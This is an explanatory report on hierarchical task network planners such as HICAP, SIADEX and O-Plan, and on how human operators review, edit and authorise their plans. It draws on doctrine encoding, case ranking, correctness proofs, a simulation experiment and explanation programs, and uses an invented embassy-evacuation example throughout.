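# How human operators inspect, edit and authorise hierarchical plans made by automated planners

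## Task hierarchies and the planners that used them

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that work out a series of steps before anyone carries them out. Such a program takes a description of the current situation, a task and a set of possible actions, and returns a plan. A hierarchical planner starts with one large task, such as evacuating an embassy, and breaks it into smaller tasks until a person or machine can carry out each remaining step directly.

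From the 1990s on, research groups in the United States, Britain and Spain built hierarchical planners for evacuations, battles and forest fires. The intended users were staff officers and fire directors, who would read the plan, change it and decide how much of it to carry out. In this report, an operator is a person who reviews, changes or approves a plan in this way. People now do a similar job for language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, sometimes after showing the user a plan. Experience with the older systems is therefore still useful for judging whether a task hierarchy makes a machine's plan easier to check.

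### How a plan grows from a task

Most of these systems use hierarchical task network (HTN) planning. In *Using Planning to Adapt to Dynamic Environments*, Austin Tate of the University of Edinburgh, who built several such planners, traces their development from NOAH and Nonlin in the 1970s through SIPE and O-Plan to SHOP.

A task is a piece of work to do. If someone can carry it out directly it is primitive; if it first needs breaking into subtasks it is compound. A method is a stored way of breaking up one compound task, together with the conditions under which a planner may use it. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and colleagues (1999), in *HICAP*, a paper on an evacuation planner of that name, write a method as an object with four parts:

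M = ⟨l, T, N, P⟩

Here l is a label, T is the task, N is a network of subtasks and P is a list of preconditions p₁, …, pₖ. The network is a pair, N = ⟨{T₁, …, Tₘ}, ≺⟩, where Tᵢ ≺ Tⱼ means Tᵢ comes before Tⱼ. When every precondition in P holds, the planner may replace T with N. If k = 0, the method is unconditional, which suits tasks that official guidance breaks down in only one way. All the tasks and methods available to a planner make up its task library.

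A small invented example will make this concrete. Its library has three methods:

| Label (l) | Task (T) | Subtasks, in order (N) | Preconditions (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evacuation | EVACUATE | GATHER, INSPECT, TRANSPORT | None |
| Embassy assembly | GATHER | CALL IN, RECEIVE | The routes to the embassy are safe |
| Escorted pick-up | GATHER | ASSIGN ESCORT, COLLECT | An escort force is available |

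INSPECT means searching the evacuees for weapons, and TRANSPORT means flying them to safety. Both are primitive, as are the four subtasks of GATHER.

Suppose that gunmen hold a road to the embassy and that an escort force is available. The planner begins with EVACUATE alone. Only one method fits, and it has no preconditions, so the planner writes GATHER, INSPECT and TRANSPORT beneath it. GATHER is still compound. Embassy assembly fails its precondition because of the gunmen, while escorted pick-up passes, and the planner adds the two subtasks of escorted pick-up. Nothing compound remains, so the plan is complete:

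```
EVACUATE              [standard evacuation]
├── GATHER            [escorted pick-up]
│   ├── ASSIGN ESCORT
│   └── COLLECT
├── INSPECT
└── TRANSPORT
```

This record of which method the planner applied to which task is the decomposition tree. The flat plan consists of the primitive steps and their order, without the tree:

```
1. ASSIGN ESCORT
2. COLLECT
3. INSPECT
4. TRANSPORT
```

The flat plan and the tree describe the same four steps. The tree shows the operator that the escort is there to gather people, which an operator with only the flat plan has to infer. With the tree, the operator can also look up GATHER in the library, find that embassy assembly was the alternative, and ask whether the road is still closed.

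If there had also been no escort force, neither method for GATHER would have applied. When that happens, a planner goes back to its earlier choices and tries a different method higher up. Here there is no other method, so it would have returned no plan.

Preconditions may also concern a future state of the world. SIADEX, a firefighting planner from the University of Granada, expands tasks in the order people will carry them out. It therefore has a predicted state of the world at every step and tests preconditions against it, according to a paper reprinted in *Notación gráfica para la representación de dominios de planificación jerárquica*, the thesis of one of SIADEX's developers, Palao Reinés (2011). The prediction can be wrong by the time people reach that step.

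The library also limits which plans the planner can produce. Ignoring preconditions, let n(T) be the number of different trees for a task T. For a primitive task, n(T) = 1. For a compound task, n(T) is the product of the subtasks' counts within each method, summed over the methods. GATHER has two trees, so EVACUATE has 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. A planner without methods that could combine any four of the six primitive steps, with repetition, would have 6⁴ = 1,296 possible sequences, most of them absurd. The methods greatly reduce the search, and every plan follows a pattern somebody wrote down, but the planner will never produce a good plan for which nobody wrote a method. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues mention a real evacuation, Operation Sharp Edge, that had to proceed from several separate sites. The three methods above cannot produce such a plan.

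### Why designers gave people a share of the planning

Much early research aimed to build planners that would work alone. By the 1990s, builders of applied systems had largely turned to mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and a program both propose and change parts of the plan.

One was that the program's knowledge was incomplete. Tate lists the assumptions on which most planning research had rested: a planner with all the relevant information, action descriptions that capture every condition and effect, and a world that only the plan changes. None of these holds in an evacuation. Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens, in *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* (Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan, 2005), explain how the gaps arise. Some facts cannot be expressed in the modelling language. Others are so specific that writing them all down would be impractical, or so specialised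 that the modellers forget them until they see a "solution" that violates them. In the invented example, the bridge on the escort's route might be too weak for its vehicles. No method mentions bridges, so the planner cannot detect the problem, but an operator who knows the town might.

This argument for human involvement depends on the operator noticing what the library lacks. They might not, because a plan that looks complete gives them no particular reason to check. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' remedy, letting the operator add a constraint and ask for a revised plan, helps only once the operator has noticed the gap.

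The other reason was that users wanted to stay in charge. Tate writes that "black box" planners are unacceptable in many situations where human responsibility is paramount. The SIADEX developers, in another paper reprinted by Palao Reinés, call a completely automated process unrealistic where lives may be in danger. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues gave the most detailed specification of what users required. After studying evacuation doctrine (the armed forces' official guidance on such operations), reviewing past cases and consulting evacuation planners, they concluded that commanders would accept a tool only if it started from doctrine, let users control how to apply doctrine to the case at hand, and offered them pieces of plans from earlier operations. *Representational Issues for Real-world Planning Systems*, a report on a workshop held in 2000, also lists understanding a plan's content and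 rationale among users' needs.

HTN planning seemed to suit this division of labour. Tate argues that its methods are of a size people already handle, typically five to eight actions, and often correspond to standard operating procedures, the prescribed sequences that organisations use for recurring tasks. An operator and a program can then discuss "how we gather people" without going through every step, while detailed search and calculation continue at lower levels.

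All of this is designers' reasoning, some of it informed by talks with users, and it seems sensible, but it is weak evidence that sharing the work produced better plans. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who favoured mixed-initiative systems, complained that the field evaluated these systems by ad hoc methods and had no agreed measures of progress. They quoted one team of experimenters who said they aimed to show "that some people can guide search, not that most people can".

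### How far the systems got

A planner can be graded as demonstrated if its builders have shown it working, tested if someone has run an experiment with it, or deployed if its intended users have used it in real operations. These grades are more useful than the term "application", which accounts of these planners often use and which covers anything from a laboratory prototype to a tool in daily service.

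| System | Maker and years | Purpose | Furthest documented stage | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-Plan | University of Edinburgh, 1980s–1990s | General planning, including crisis response | Demonstrated | I-X, a set of planning tools, and its planner I-Plan |
| SIPE-2/SOCAP | SRI International, early 1990s | Joint military operations | Demonstrated as a prototype | No documented deployment of SOCAP |
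| HICAP | US Naval Research Laboratory and University of Maryland, late 1990s | Evacuation of civilians | Tested in simulation | Planned inclusion in a Navy decision-support system |
| PASSAT | SRI International, early 2000s | Special-operations planning | Demonstrated as a prototype | No documented deployment |
| CADET | Carnegie Group, from 1996 | Army battle plans | Tested with army staff | Influence on a later military programme, RAID |
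| SIADEX | University of Granada, from 2003 | Forest firefighting | Connected to the fire service's software; use on real fires planned | A commercial planner, sold by the spin-off company IActive |

None of the six has a documented deployment for its original purpose. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues wrote in 1999 that nobody had deployed an intelligent planning tool for evacuations, and they attributed this to the lack of the features on their list. HICAP had those features, but it had been tested only in simulations of a single subtask in two scenarios, where it did better than three default strategies. Controlled studies with military planners had not yet been done. Six years later, Ferguson and colleagues opened their workshop volume by remarking that "few successful" mixed-initiative systems had been fielded.

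The two older systems were built for research. *Applying an AI Planner to Military Operations Planning* (Wilkins and Desimone, 1993) presents SOCAP as a prototype that joined the SIPE-2 planner to a colour map display to draft joint courses of action, the candidate plans from which a commander chooses. O-Plan had American and British defence sponsors, and its ideas passed into I-X. Tate lists applications of I-X from search and rescue to help desks, but the list does not establish that I-X was used in operations.

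CADET, which filled in the detail of an outline battle plan, came closer to its intended users. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) reports an experiment by a US Army battle laboratory with ICCES, a decision aid for brigade staffs that included CADET. Wikipedia's *Course of Action Display and Evaluation Tool* classes CADET as a research prototype and adds that it influenced RAID, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, which produced technology that the Army and the Marine Corps adopted. That adoption is weak evidence that operators of the later technology ever saw a task hierarchy.

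SIADEX is the hardest to classify. The Andalusian environment ministry paid for it, and the region's fire service was a customer. Castillo, Fdez-Olivares and colleagues (2006), in *ICAPS 2006 System Demonstrations*, reported that the work was 75% complete and expected to test the planner on real fires that summer and deploy it fully in the summer of 2007. Castillo, Fdez-Olivares and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing the impact of AI Planning on end users*, reported that staff could call the planner from a button in their mapping software, but they described the project as still under way and gave no account of a fire fought with one of its plans. A December 2008 entry in the Spanish environment ministry's catalogue, MITECO's *Inventario de tecnologías disponibles en España para la lucha contra la desertificación*, describes what the system could do and names IActive as its seller, but gives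 no record of use either.

The planner also found customers outside the fire service. Palao Reinés's thesis reports that IActive, a company he co-founded and so has an interest in, used it to build an evacuation planner for Spain's Military Emergencies Unit. Only one application in the thesis was already installed with its client, and it helped tourists in Granada decide what to visit. In the fire service, SIADEX had been part of a wider information system called SIGDIF. In 2024 the regional government presented a new SIGDIF based on fiResponse, a commercial product from Tecnosylva. In its description of the new system, esmartcity.es (2024) lists a module for designing and following operational plans but does not list an automated planner.

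This record is informative about design, because the systems' builders had to work out in detail how a person might read, alter and authorise a task hierarchy. It contains much less evidence about how operators use such a tool after a year of real emergencies.

### Conformity and checking

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe HICAP's plans as "sound according to doctrine". This means that the plans agree with the task library, not that they will necessarily work.

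One of their cases, from Operation Eastern Exit, the American evacuation of Mogadishu in 1991, shows the value of conformity. Doctrine requires a search of evacuees before military transport, but nobody assigned that task to any team on the ground, and an evacuee produced a weapon during a helicopter flight. Someone confiscated it at once. In the invented library, the standard method places INSPECT under every EVACUATE, so the plan includes the search unless somebody deletes it. HICAP also displayed tasks next to the military units responsible for them, so a user could look for any task without a unit.

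An operator who checks only whether a plan conforms to doctrine can approve plans that will fail and reject better ones. A conforming plan can fail because the planner chose embassy assembly based on yesterday's report that the routes were safe, when they are no longer safe. It can also fail because it includes INSPECT for a thousand people when the helicopters can wait only an hour, which the planner can miss if no method mentions time. Sometimes a plan is better because it departs from doctrine. Doctrine calls for a forward command element to arrive before the main evacuation force, but Muñoz-Avila and colleagues note that there is sometimes no time for that, and the commander has to adapt.

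Whether the tree helps an operator catch such faults has to be measured. A plan is checkable for a given fault if reviewers find that fault more often or faster than they do in another presentation of the same plan. The tree might well make a missing INSPECT checkable, because the gap appears directly under EVACUATE, while a reader of the flat plan would have to remember that a search belongs there. The tree is less likely to help with the helicopters' waiting time, which neither drawing shows. A fair test would be to give reviewers the same faulty plan in both forms, count the faults they find and record how long they take.

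## Writing doctrine and standard procedures into the task library

A plan that conforms to the task library can be only as good as the library. People write the library for an evacuation planner from manuals, procedures and reports on past operations, which are in prose meant for readers who can fill gaps for themselves. HICAP's developers described in some detail how they turned such prose into tasks, orderings and conditions that their American evacuation planner could test.

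### From a manual to a set of tasks

The HICAP team began by reading unclassified documents on evacuation doctrine and earlier evacuations, and by interviewing specialists at the Center for Naval Analyses. *Case-Based Reasoning for Decision Making*, a progress report by Nau and Munoz-Avila (1999) to their Navy sponsor, gives the total as more than 200 "tasks and cases", where a case is a record of how people carried out a task in a past operation. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues counted more than 200 tasks from doctrine alone, so the exact size of the doctrine library is a little uncertain. The team also held back several cases because it first wanted to show that the idea worked.

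The team divided an evacuation into its main tasks, which include preparing an intermediate staging base, inserting a forward command element, inserting the main force, processing the evacuees and preparing a safe haven. It recorded which tasks come before others, and then which military unit is usually responsible for each task.

Some of the meaning of a rule can disappear at this stage. Doctrine requires the forward command element to arrive early enough to plan the arrival of the main force. An ordering relation can record only this much:

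INSERT FORWARD COMMAND ELEMENT ≺ INSERT MAIN FORCE

The ordering relation holds even if the forward element lands only five minutes ahead, which leaves no time to plan. HICAP's tasks had no durations in 1999, though its developers listed them as future work, so a plan could satisfy the ordering without achieving the rule's purpose.

The methods come after the tasks and orderings. When a doctrine task has only one method and that method is unconditional, HICAP displays the task already expanded, since the operator has nothing to choose.

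However, doctrine does not specify plans down to primitive steps. *Using Guidelines to Constrain Interactive Case-Based HTN Planning* (Muñoz-Avila, McFarlane and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes strategic decisions (whether to evacuate at all), operational decisions (the size and type of force to send) and tactical decisions (which resources to give to which task). Doctrine offers guidelines for the first two but covers tactical decisions only partly. The team took the remaining methods from SOPs and from reports on past evacuations.

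### When a procedure or a precedent applies

HICAP stores the conditions on these tactical methods as questions with expected answers. How closely the operator's answers have to match depends on the origin of the method:

| Origin of the method | Ways to break up the task | When the operator may apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | One | Always |
| SOP | Several | Only after answering every question, with every answer matching |
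| Case from a past operation | Several | Even if some questions have no answer, or some answers differ |

If an SOP matches completely, the operator should use it. Otherwise the operator should use the most similar case. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues require a complete match for SOPs because, they say, SOPs are typically rigid in their use. The looser rule for cases is reasonable because no emergency repeats an earlier one exactly, and a planner that required a full match would often have nothing to offer. But the weaker test then applies to the material with less official backing. An SOP normally has an organisation's approval, while a case records what one commander did once, perhaps under conditions that nobody wrote down.

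To rank the cases, HICAP compares each case c with the current situation q:

score(q, c) = (matches − mismatches) / size(c)

Here size(c) is the number of question-and-answer pairs in case c. Suppose a past case for GATHER, the invented example's task of collecting the evacuees, has four pairs. The operator's answers match two and contradict one, and the operator has not answered the last question. The score is (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25. A second case has only one pair, which matches, so it scores 1/1 = 1 and goes to the top of the list.

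The second case may have ranked first only because its author recorded very little about it. The formula also gives every question the same weight, so a question about gunmen on the road counts no more than one about rain. These are good reasons to leave the choice to the operator, as HICAP does. But an operator who wanted to know why a case ranked first would have had little help, because the developers still listed a way of justifying the rankings as future work.

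*SiN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and colleagues, 2001) presented an algorithm for HICAP that corrected part of this. Each case now had preconditions, all of which must hold, and separate preferences, which affect only its rank. For example, one case moves people by helicopter and another by road. The helicopter case has available helicopters as a precondition and fine weather as a preference. The road case has available vehicles as a precondition, and rain and no immediate danger to the evacuees as preferences. When both kinds of transport are available, it is raining and nobody is in immediate danger, the program suggests the road, but the operator may still choose the helicopters. If no helicopters are available, the operator cannot choose the helicopter case.

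### One dialogue: where to assemble the evacuees

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues give an example from the original version of HICAP in which the operator selects the task of choosing assembly areas. The standard procedure is to gather everyone at the embassy. HICAP lists this and the other methods for the task beside a set of questions. The questions that occur most often among the best-ranked methods appear at the top.

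One question is whether there are hostile forces between the embassy and the evacuees. The operator answers "uncertain". A case for that situation now matches perfectly and moves to the top, and the operator selects it. HICAP then adds two subtasks to the tree, one to send an unmanned aircraft to look and one to determine whether hostile forces are present.

Sending the aircraft is a primitive step. Determining whether hostile forces are present is compound, so it opens another dialogue, in which the operator selects the alternative where the aircraft detects them. That leads to the task of handling the hostile forces, and to a further question about them. When the operator answers yes, the situation matches a case from Eastern Exit, the Mogadishu evacuation. Choosing that case adds two primitive steps, and this part of the tree now looks like this:

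```
SELECT ASSEMBLY AREAS               [presence of hostiles unknown]
├── SEND UNMANNED AIRCRAFT
└── DETERMINE HOSTILE PRESENCE      [aircraft detects hostiles]
    └── HANDLE HOSTILE PRESENCE     [case from Eastern Exit]
        ├── ASSIGN DISSUASIVE ESCORT
        └── ESCORT EVACUEES TO EMBASSY
```

Besides filtering the methods, the questions make operators state their assumptions. An operator who had assumed that the road was clear now has to say so or answer "uncertain", which adds a step to the plan for finding out. This is probably the most useful thing about writing conditions as questions, but it works only for dangers that the people who wrote the library thought to ask about.

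The last choice in the dialogue also shows how hard it is to judge a precedent. Two papers by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, published the same year and citing the same history of Eastern Exit, give different accounts of the operation. In the paper on HICAP's design, an escorted transport gathered all the evacuees into the embassy. In the paper on the simulation experiment, only some of the evacuees reached the embassy, because no escorted transports were available to collect the others. An operator who chooses an escort because it worked in Mogadishu is relying on the first account, and the tree doesn't show that another exists.

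HICAP automatically checks its cases for overlap. When the conditions of one case are a subset of another's, the case with fewer conditions can prevent the other from ever appearing, so the program warns the user, who decides which of the two to revise or delete. The check does not detect cases that misreport what happened, so somebody has to find those by going back to the history.

### What a match with doctrine proves

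The SiN algorithm came with a proof of correctness, which gives an exact answer to what conformity can guarantee. Let T be the tasks to carry out, S the current state of the world, I an incomplete library of methods and descriptions of primitive steps, and B a collection of cases. A fuller library D is consistent with I and B if it contains every one of their entries, either as it stands or in a more general form. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues proved two statements, for tasks that people carry out in a fixed order:

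1. If SiN returns a plan p, then p is a solution to (T, S, D) for every D consistent with I ∪ B.
2. If SiN finds no plan, then there is at least one D consistent with I ∪ B for which (T, S, D) has no solution.

The proof shows, one decomposition at a time, that a conventional planner with the fuller library D could have decomposed each task the same way SiN did, and so could have arrived at the same plan.

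The first statement is useful to an operator because it means that a plan still conforms after somebody adds the missing methods. But every D in the proof contains everything in I and B, including any mistakes. If the library has a method that sends heavy trucks over a weak bridge, so does every D, and a plan that uses the method is still correct in the sense of the proof. The state S can also contain mistakes, because the operator's answers become part of it. If an operator wrongly reports that helicopters are available, a plan that relies on them will be provably correct, but nobody will be able to carry it out.

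The second statement means that when the program returns no plan, the evacuation may still be possible by a method nobody has written down.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how much plans can vary while conforming to the same library. They gave SiN 22 methods and 51 cases for evacuations, generated 100 situations at random, and replaced the human operator with a program that preferred either helicopters or ground vehicles. They then simulated each of the 200 resulting plans ten times. When the program preferred helicopters, the evacuation took 38.5 hours on average and 11% of the evacuees became casualties. When it preferred ground vehicles, the figures were 48.1 hours and 16%. The percentages depend on assumptions in the simulation, including that land travel is generally riskier, so they are not a forecast for real evacuations. They do show that conforming to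 the library leaves open some choices that affect how many people become casualties.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call doctrine idealised and write that commanders must always adapt it. In Eastern Exit, the danger to the evacuees was so immediate that parts of the task force went in together, without sending a forward command element ahead. A check against doctrine would have correctly flagged the missing step, but a commander who added it might have arrived too late.

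Doctrine also changes. HICAP's developers worked from the second draft of a 1994 manual, and by 2001 they were citing a 1997 publication. When an armed force revises its doctrine, somebody has to revise the tasks and methods too. Until then, plans built from them follow the old doctrine.

### The simulation experiment

HICAP's developers, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, tested whether their tool led to plans that worked. They used a single subtask, moving 64 evacuees, eight to a vehicle, from a crossroads outside a city to the embassy inside it. The four possible plans used armoured trucks or transport helicopters, each with or without an armed escort. The enemy consisted of two-person teams with rifles and a missile launcher. The two scenarios differed only in whether the launchers fired anti-tank or anti-aircraft missiles.

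One researcher ran a military simulator of a kind used in training exercises, while another used HICAP to choose a plan. The second researcher did not know what weapons the enemy had and could find out only by following up HICAP's questions. The team ran each of the four plans ten times in each scenario, making 80 runs of about fifteen minutes. Average losses were as follows:

| Plan | Evacuee casualties, anti-tank scenario | Military teams lost, anti-tank scenario | Evacuee casualties, anti-aircraft scenario | Military teams lost, anti-aircraft scenario |
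|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 6.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Trucks with tank escort | 3.2 | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Helicopters | 56.0 | 7.0 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| Helicopters with attack-helicopter escort | 0 | 0.8 | 20.0 | 6.3 |

Using HICAP, the researcher chose escorted helicopters against the anti-tank missiles and escorted trucks against the anti-aircraft missiles, and no evacuees became casualties in either scenario. The developers compared this with three simple strategies. Choosing at random would have led to an average of 16.4 evacuee casualties in the anti-tank scenario and 21 in the anti-aircraft scenario. Always sending an escort, by land or air, would have led to 1.6 and 10. Always using escorted trucks, the most common choice in recent evacuations, would have led to 3.2 and 0.

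HICAP's advantage over random choice is large, but random choice is a weak baseline. The results are much closer against the common strategy, which is a fairer comparison. In the anti-aircraft scenario, the common strategy is to send escorted trucks, which the researcher using HICAP also chose. In the anti-tank scenario, the average difference is 3.2 evacuees lost, with a standard deviation of 10.1 over ten runs. Losing 32 evacuees in one run and none in the other nine would produce the same figures. The difference in military losses, 7.4 teams against 0.8, is much firmer evidence that escorted helicopters were the better choice.

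The 80 runs are also weaker evidence about HICAP than they seem. They measure the four plans fairly well, but they include only two choices made with the tool, one per scenario, both by the same researcher. The experiment makes it plausible that good questions can lead a user to the fact that matters, here the type of missile. It does not test whether people could check HICAP's plans, since nobody had to find a fault in one and nobody compared the decomposition tree with a flat plan.

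### Who could change the library

HICAP's operators could see the doctrine tasks and delete or replace them for a particular evacuation. Operators of SIADEX, the Spanish firefighting planner, had much less control over theirs.

Andalusia's fire service had described its firefighting protocols only in training and working documents. Castillo and colleagues therefore wrote the tasks and methods by hand, in an extended version of PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. They kept these definitions away from the fire service's staff, so that only a planning specialist could change them.

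Staff could query and update information on 341 brigades, 94 pumping vehicles and 27 spraying helicopters through an ordinary web browser. An early SIADEX paper, which Palao Reinés reprints in his thesis, described a similar browser view for both objects and activities. By the time of *ICAPS 2006 System Demonstrations*, however, only the development team could see the tasks and actions. A fire director could correct a helicopter's location but could not change a method for using helicopters that they suspected was out of date, or look up the alternatives to it.

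The developers, Castillo and colleagues, wrote that they "were not happy with this decision" and thought it severely reduced the staff's independence. They saw no alternative at the time, because they could not expect firefighters to learn a formal language for describing processes. They hoped this would change as the regional administration gradually introduced such languages.

Two of their other projects suggested how this might work. In a distance-learning system, instructors already labelled course materials with their order, difficulty and prerequisites, and a program turned those labels into a task library. In a project on combining web services, a program translated existing descriptions of business processes into tasks. Each simple process became a primitive task, and each composite process became a compound task with a method. In both projects, people could change the planner's library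 by editing descriptions they already maintained for their own work.

This would give operators real control, but it has a drawback that Castillo and colleagues do not discuss. If changes go straight into the library without passing through a specialist, who may notice that a new method contradicts an old one, a careless edit can affect the next plan. An organisation that let its fire directors edit the methods would still want the edits reviewed, preferably by somebody who understood both fires and planners.

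SIADEX's later commercial development made it possible for many more people to write task libraries, though a fire director would still have needed an engineer to change a method. In his 2011 thesis, Palao Reinés wrote that few people, most of them planning researchers, knew how to write a task library, and he saw this as a serious obstacle to wider use. His answer was a graphical notation in which boxes and arrows stand for tasks, methods and their order, along with a commercial editor for drawing them. He designed it for software engineers with no background in planning.

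Control over the methods would have mattered even if no fire director had ever used SIADEX at a fire. According to Canal UGR's *Researchers of the UGR develop an intelligent system*, a University of Granada news item published before the system was finished, SIADEX would at first serve mainly to train firefighting staff. MITECO also lists training as one of the system's two intended uses, and expected trainees to learn the firefighting protocols by working with the versions encoded in it. Trainees could then have learned a mistake in a method and later fought fires without the planner, with no reason to trace what they had learned to its code.

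## Reading, explaining and verifying a hierarchical plan

An operator who cannot change the task library still has to judge the plans built from it. A hierarchical planner can give the operator three things that a flat plan lacks: the purpose of each step, a choice of how much detail to read, and a list of what remains undecided. O-Plan, the Edinburgh planner, kept all three. Later researchers wrote programs that use the same kind of record to explain individual steps, and programs that check whether a whole plan is consistent with its task library.

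### What O-Plan kept alongside the steps

O-Plan held the emerging plan in a data structure called the plan state. *O-Plan2* (Tate, Drabble and Kirby, 1994) describes its main parts. The plan network contains the activities and their order, which may be partial, so that either of two unordered activities can come first. The goal structure records why the plan looks as it does, by linking each condition to the step that makes it true. The agenda lists the flaws the planner still has to deal with.

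The invented evacuation can show how these parts work, once its four primitive steps have conditions and effects:

| Step | What must be true first | What the step makes true |
|---|---|---|
| ASSIGN ESCORT | An escort force is available | The escort is ready |
| COLLECT | The escort is ready | The evacuees are together |
| INSPECT | The evacuees are together | The evacuees are free of weapons |
| TRANSPORT | The evacuees are together | The evacuees are safe |

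TRANSPORT does not depend on the search, because a helicopter can take off with unsearched passengers. In this library, INSPECT is in the plan only because the standard evacuation method includes it.

The goal structure would contain three links between steps, which planning researchers call causal links. ASSIGN ESCORT makes the escort ready for COLLECT, and COLLECT brings the evacuees together for both INSPECT and TRANSPORT. An operator who wants to postpone COLLECT can see from these links that two later steps depend on it. If the evacuees scatter after COLLECT, the operator can also see which steps are now at risk, whereas a flat plan shows only that COLLECT is finished. Tate reports in *Authority Management* that an interactive planning assistant from Britain's Alvey research programme used plan records of this kind for browsing, explaining and monitoring plans.

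The tree also lets an operator choose a level of detail. One level down from EVACUATE, the plan reads GATHER, INSPECT, TRANSPORT, and the operator can open GATHER to see how it will happen. This is more useful for large plans than for one with four steps. HICAP's library had more than 200 doctrine tasks, and army officers had difficulty reading machine-made battle plans presented as large tables. O-Plan also offered several views. In *An Engineer's Approach to the Application of Knowledge Based Planning and Scheduling*, Tate, Drabble and Dalton (1995) distinguish plan views, such as charts and structure diagrams, from world views, such as simulations and animations.

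Reading a plan at a high level has a drawback if the planner has not finished it. Tate points out that an unfinished plan stands for a set of more detailed plans, because it leaves open the lower-level actions, their order and the objects they use. Before the planner chooses a method for GATHER, the plan "GATHER, INSPECT, TRANSPORT" covers both embassy assembly and escorted pick-up, so an operator who approves it at that point is approving either one.

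The agenda helps with this by listing the open matters. O-Plan starts with a plan that is complete but flawed, and works through the flaws. Tate's examples include abstract actions that still need expanding, conditions that nothing satisfies, steps that interfere with each other, too many demands on a resource, and faults in timing. After the planner has applied the standard evacuation method, but before it has decided how to gather people, the agenda for the invented plan might contain these entries:

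- GATHER has no method yet.
- Nothing yet brings the evacuees together for INSPECT.
- Nothing yet brings the evacuees together for TRANSPORT.

Choosing escorted pick-up removes all three, but it adds the question of which force will provide the escort.

Some flaws arise because the plan leaves some steps unordered. When O-Plan checks whether a condition holds at some point in the plan, the result can be yes, no or maybe. If it is maybe, O-Plan also gives ways to make the condition certain. Suppose another part of the plan sends the escort force to guard the airfield, and that step is not ordered relative to COLLECT. The escort may not be ready when COLLECT begins, and one remedy is to put COLLECT first.

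An empty agenda means only that no known flaws in the plan are left to process. O-Plan has one processing routine for each type of flaw, so a problem outside those types never reaches the agenda. The weak bridge on the escort's route, for example, would not appear there.

### Why is this step in the plan?

O-Plan's records let a person trace the purpose of a step by hand. Researchers at Ulm University later wrote a program to do this for hybrid planning, which combines task decomposition with causal links. In *User-Centered Planning*, Bercher, Höller and colleagues argue that people plan the same way, refining complex tasks step by step and considering what causes what.

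Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, treat an explanation as a logical proof that a step is necessary. Two kinds of fact go into the proof. CR(s, p, s′) means that step s makes condition p true for step s′. DR(s, m, s′) means that method m introduced s when the planner broke up s′. Writing Nec(s) for "s is necessary", the rules are:

- If s was in the plan at the start, then Nec(s).
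- If s achieves one of the stated goals, then Nec(s).
- If CR(s, p, s′) and Nec(s′), then Nec(s).
- If DR(s, m, s′) and Nec(s′), then Nec(s).

To explain a step, the program follows these facts upward until it reaches a goal or something that the user asked for. If an operator asks why the evacuation plan contains ASSIGN ESCORT, one possible proof, read from the top of the tree down, is:

| Conclusion | Reason |
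|---|---|
| EVACUATE is necessary | The operator asked for it |
| GATHER is necessary | Standard evacuation introduced it under EVACUATE |
| COLLECT is necessary | Escorted pick-up introduced it under GATHER |
| ASSIGN ESCORT is necessary | It makes the escort ready for COLLECT |

In plain words, the escort must be ready so that the team can collect the evacuees, which is how this plan gathers them for the evacuation. Seegebarth and colleagues' prototype produced only the formal proof. They left its conversion into text, speech or graphics to later work.

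Even this small plan gives the program at least four ways to explain the step. One is that ASSIGN ESCORT is part of escorted pick-up. Three more rely on COLLECT, each giving a different reason COLLECT is necessary: it belongs to GATHER, INSPECT depends on it, and TRANSPORT depends on it. Causal links between higher-level tasks may provide more explanations.

The number of explanations grows quickly in larger plans. Seegebarth and colleagues tried their program on a plan with 26 primitive steps and 21 higher-level tasks, and gave it two seconds for each of the 47. It found an average of 961 explanations per step or task, and for 37 of the 47 it found them all. The largest count was 8,147, for a step on which the program ran out of time, so the true number may be higher. It is therefore easy to find an explanation but hard to choose one that suits the person who asked. The paper suggests considering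 the explanation's length, the user's familiarity with the tasks and the importance of the steps, but leaves the choice of measures to future user studies.

The program can shorten an explanation by referring to higher-level tasks instead of the steps beneath them. A higher-level task inherits the causal links of its steps, except for links that begin and end within the task. For example, GATHER brings the evacuees together for TRANSPORT, so an operator who isn't interested in escorts can get an explanation that mentions only those two tasks. The program can also describe goals at a higher level. In the paper's example, a phone user wants to send a picture, and the method is email. A literal explanation would be that the user's goal is to have the picture attached to an email. If the library also defines "picture transferred" as something that email, fax or a multimedia message can achieve,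 the program can give the more sensible reason that the user wants to transfer the picture.

Operators can also ask why one step comes before another. Often the earlier step supplies a condition for the later one. Sometimes the planner imposes an order to stop a step from undoing a condition that another step needs. Explaining the order of higher-level tasks takes more care because they can overlap. In another of the paper's examples, a user opens the photo album, finds no suitable picture, switches to the camera, takes one and then selects it. Opening the album and selecting the picture both belong to "display picture", while the camera steps belong to "obtain picture". "Display picture" therefore starts before "obtain picture" and ends after it, though somebody reading only these two higher-level tasks might assume that one finishes before the other starts.

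The planner chose escorted pick-up over embassy assembly because of the gunmen on the road. None of the four explanations for ASSIGN ESCORT mentions them, since the proof covers only the chosen method. Seegebarth and colleagues note that a step can be necessary in their sense even if a different plan could do without it. If the gunmen left, the program would still classify the escort as necessary, because this plan still uses it. To find out whether the evacuation needs an escort, an operator has to look at the other methods for GATHER and the conditions that ruled them out.

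The only explanation for INSPECT is that standard evacuation includes it, because no later step depends on the search. A much better reason would be that an evacuee produced a weapon on a helicopter flight out of Mogadishu, but that incident isn't in the library. The people who write the library could give INSPECT a causal explanation by making the search a condition of TRANSPORT. But then the planner could never produce a plan that flies people out unsearched, even when there is no time to search them.

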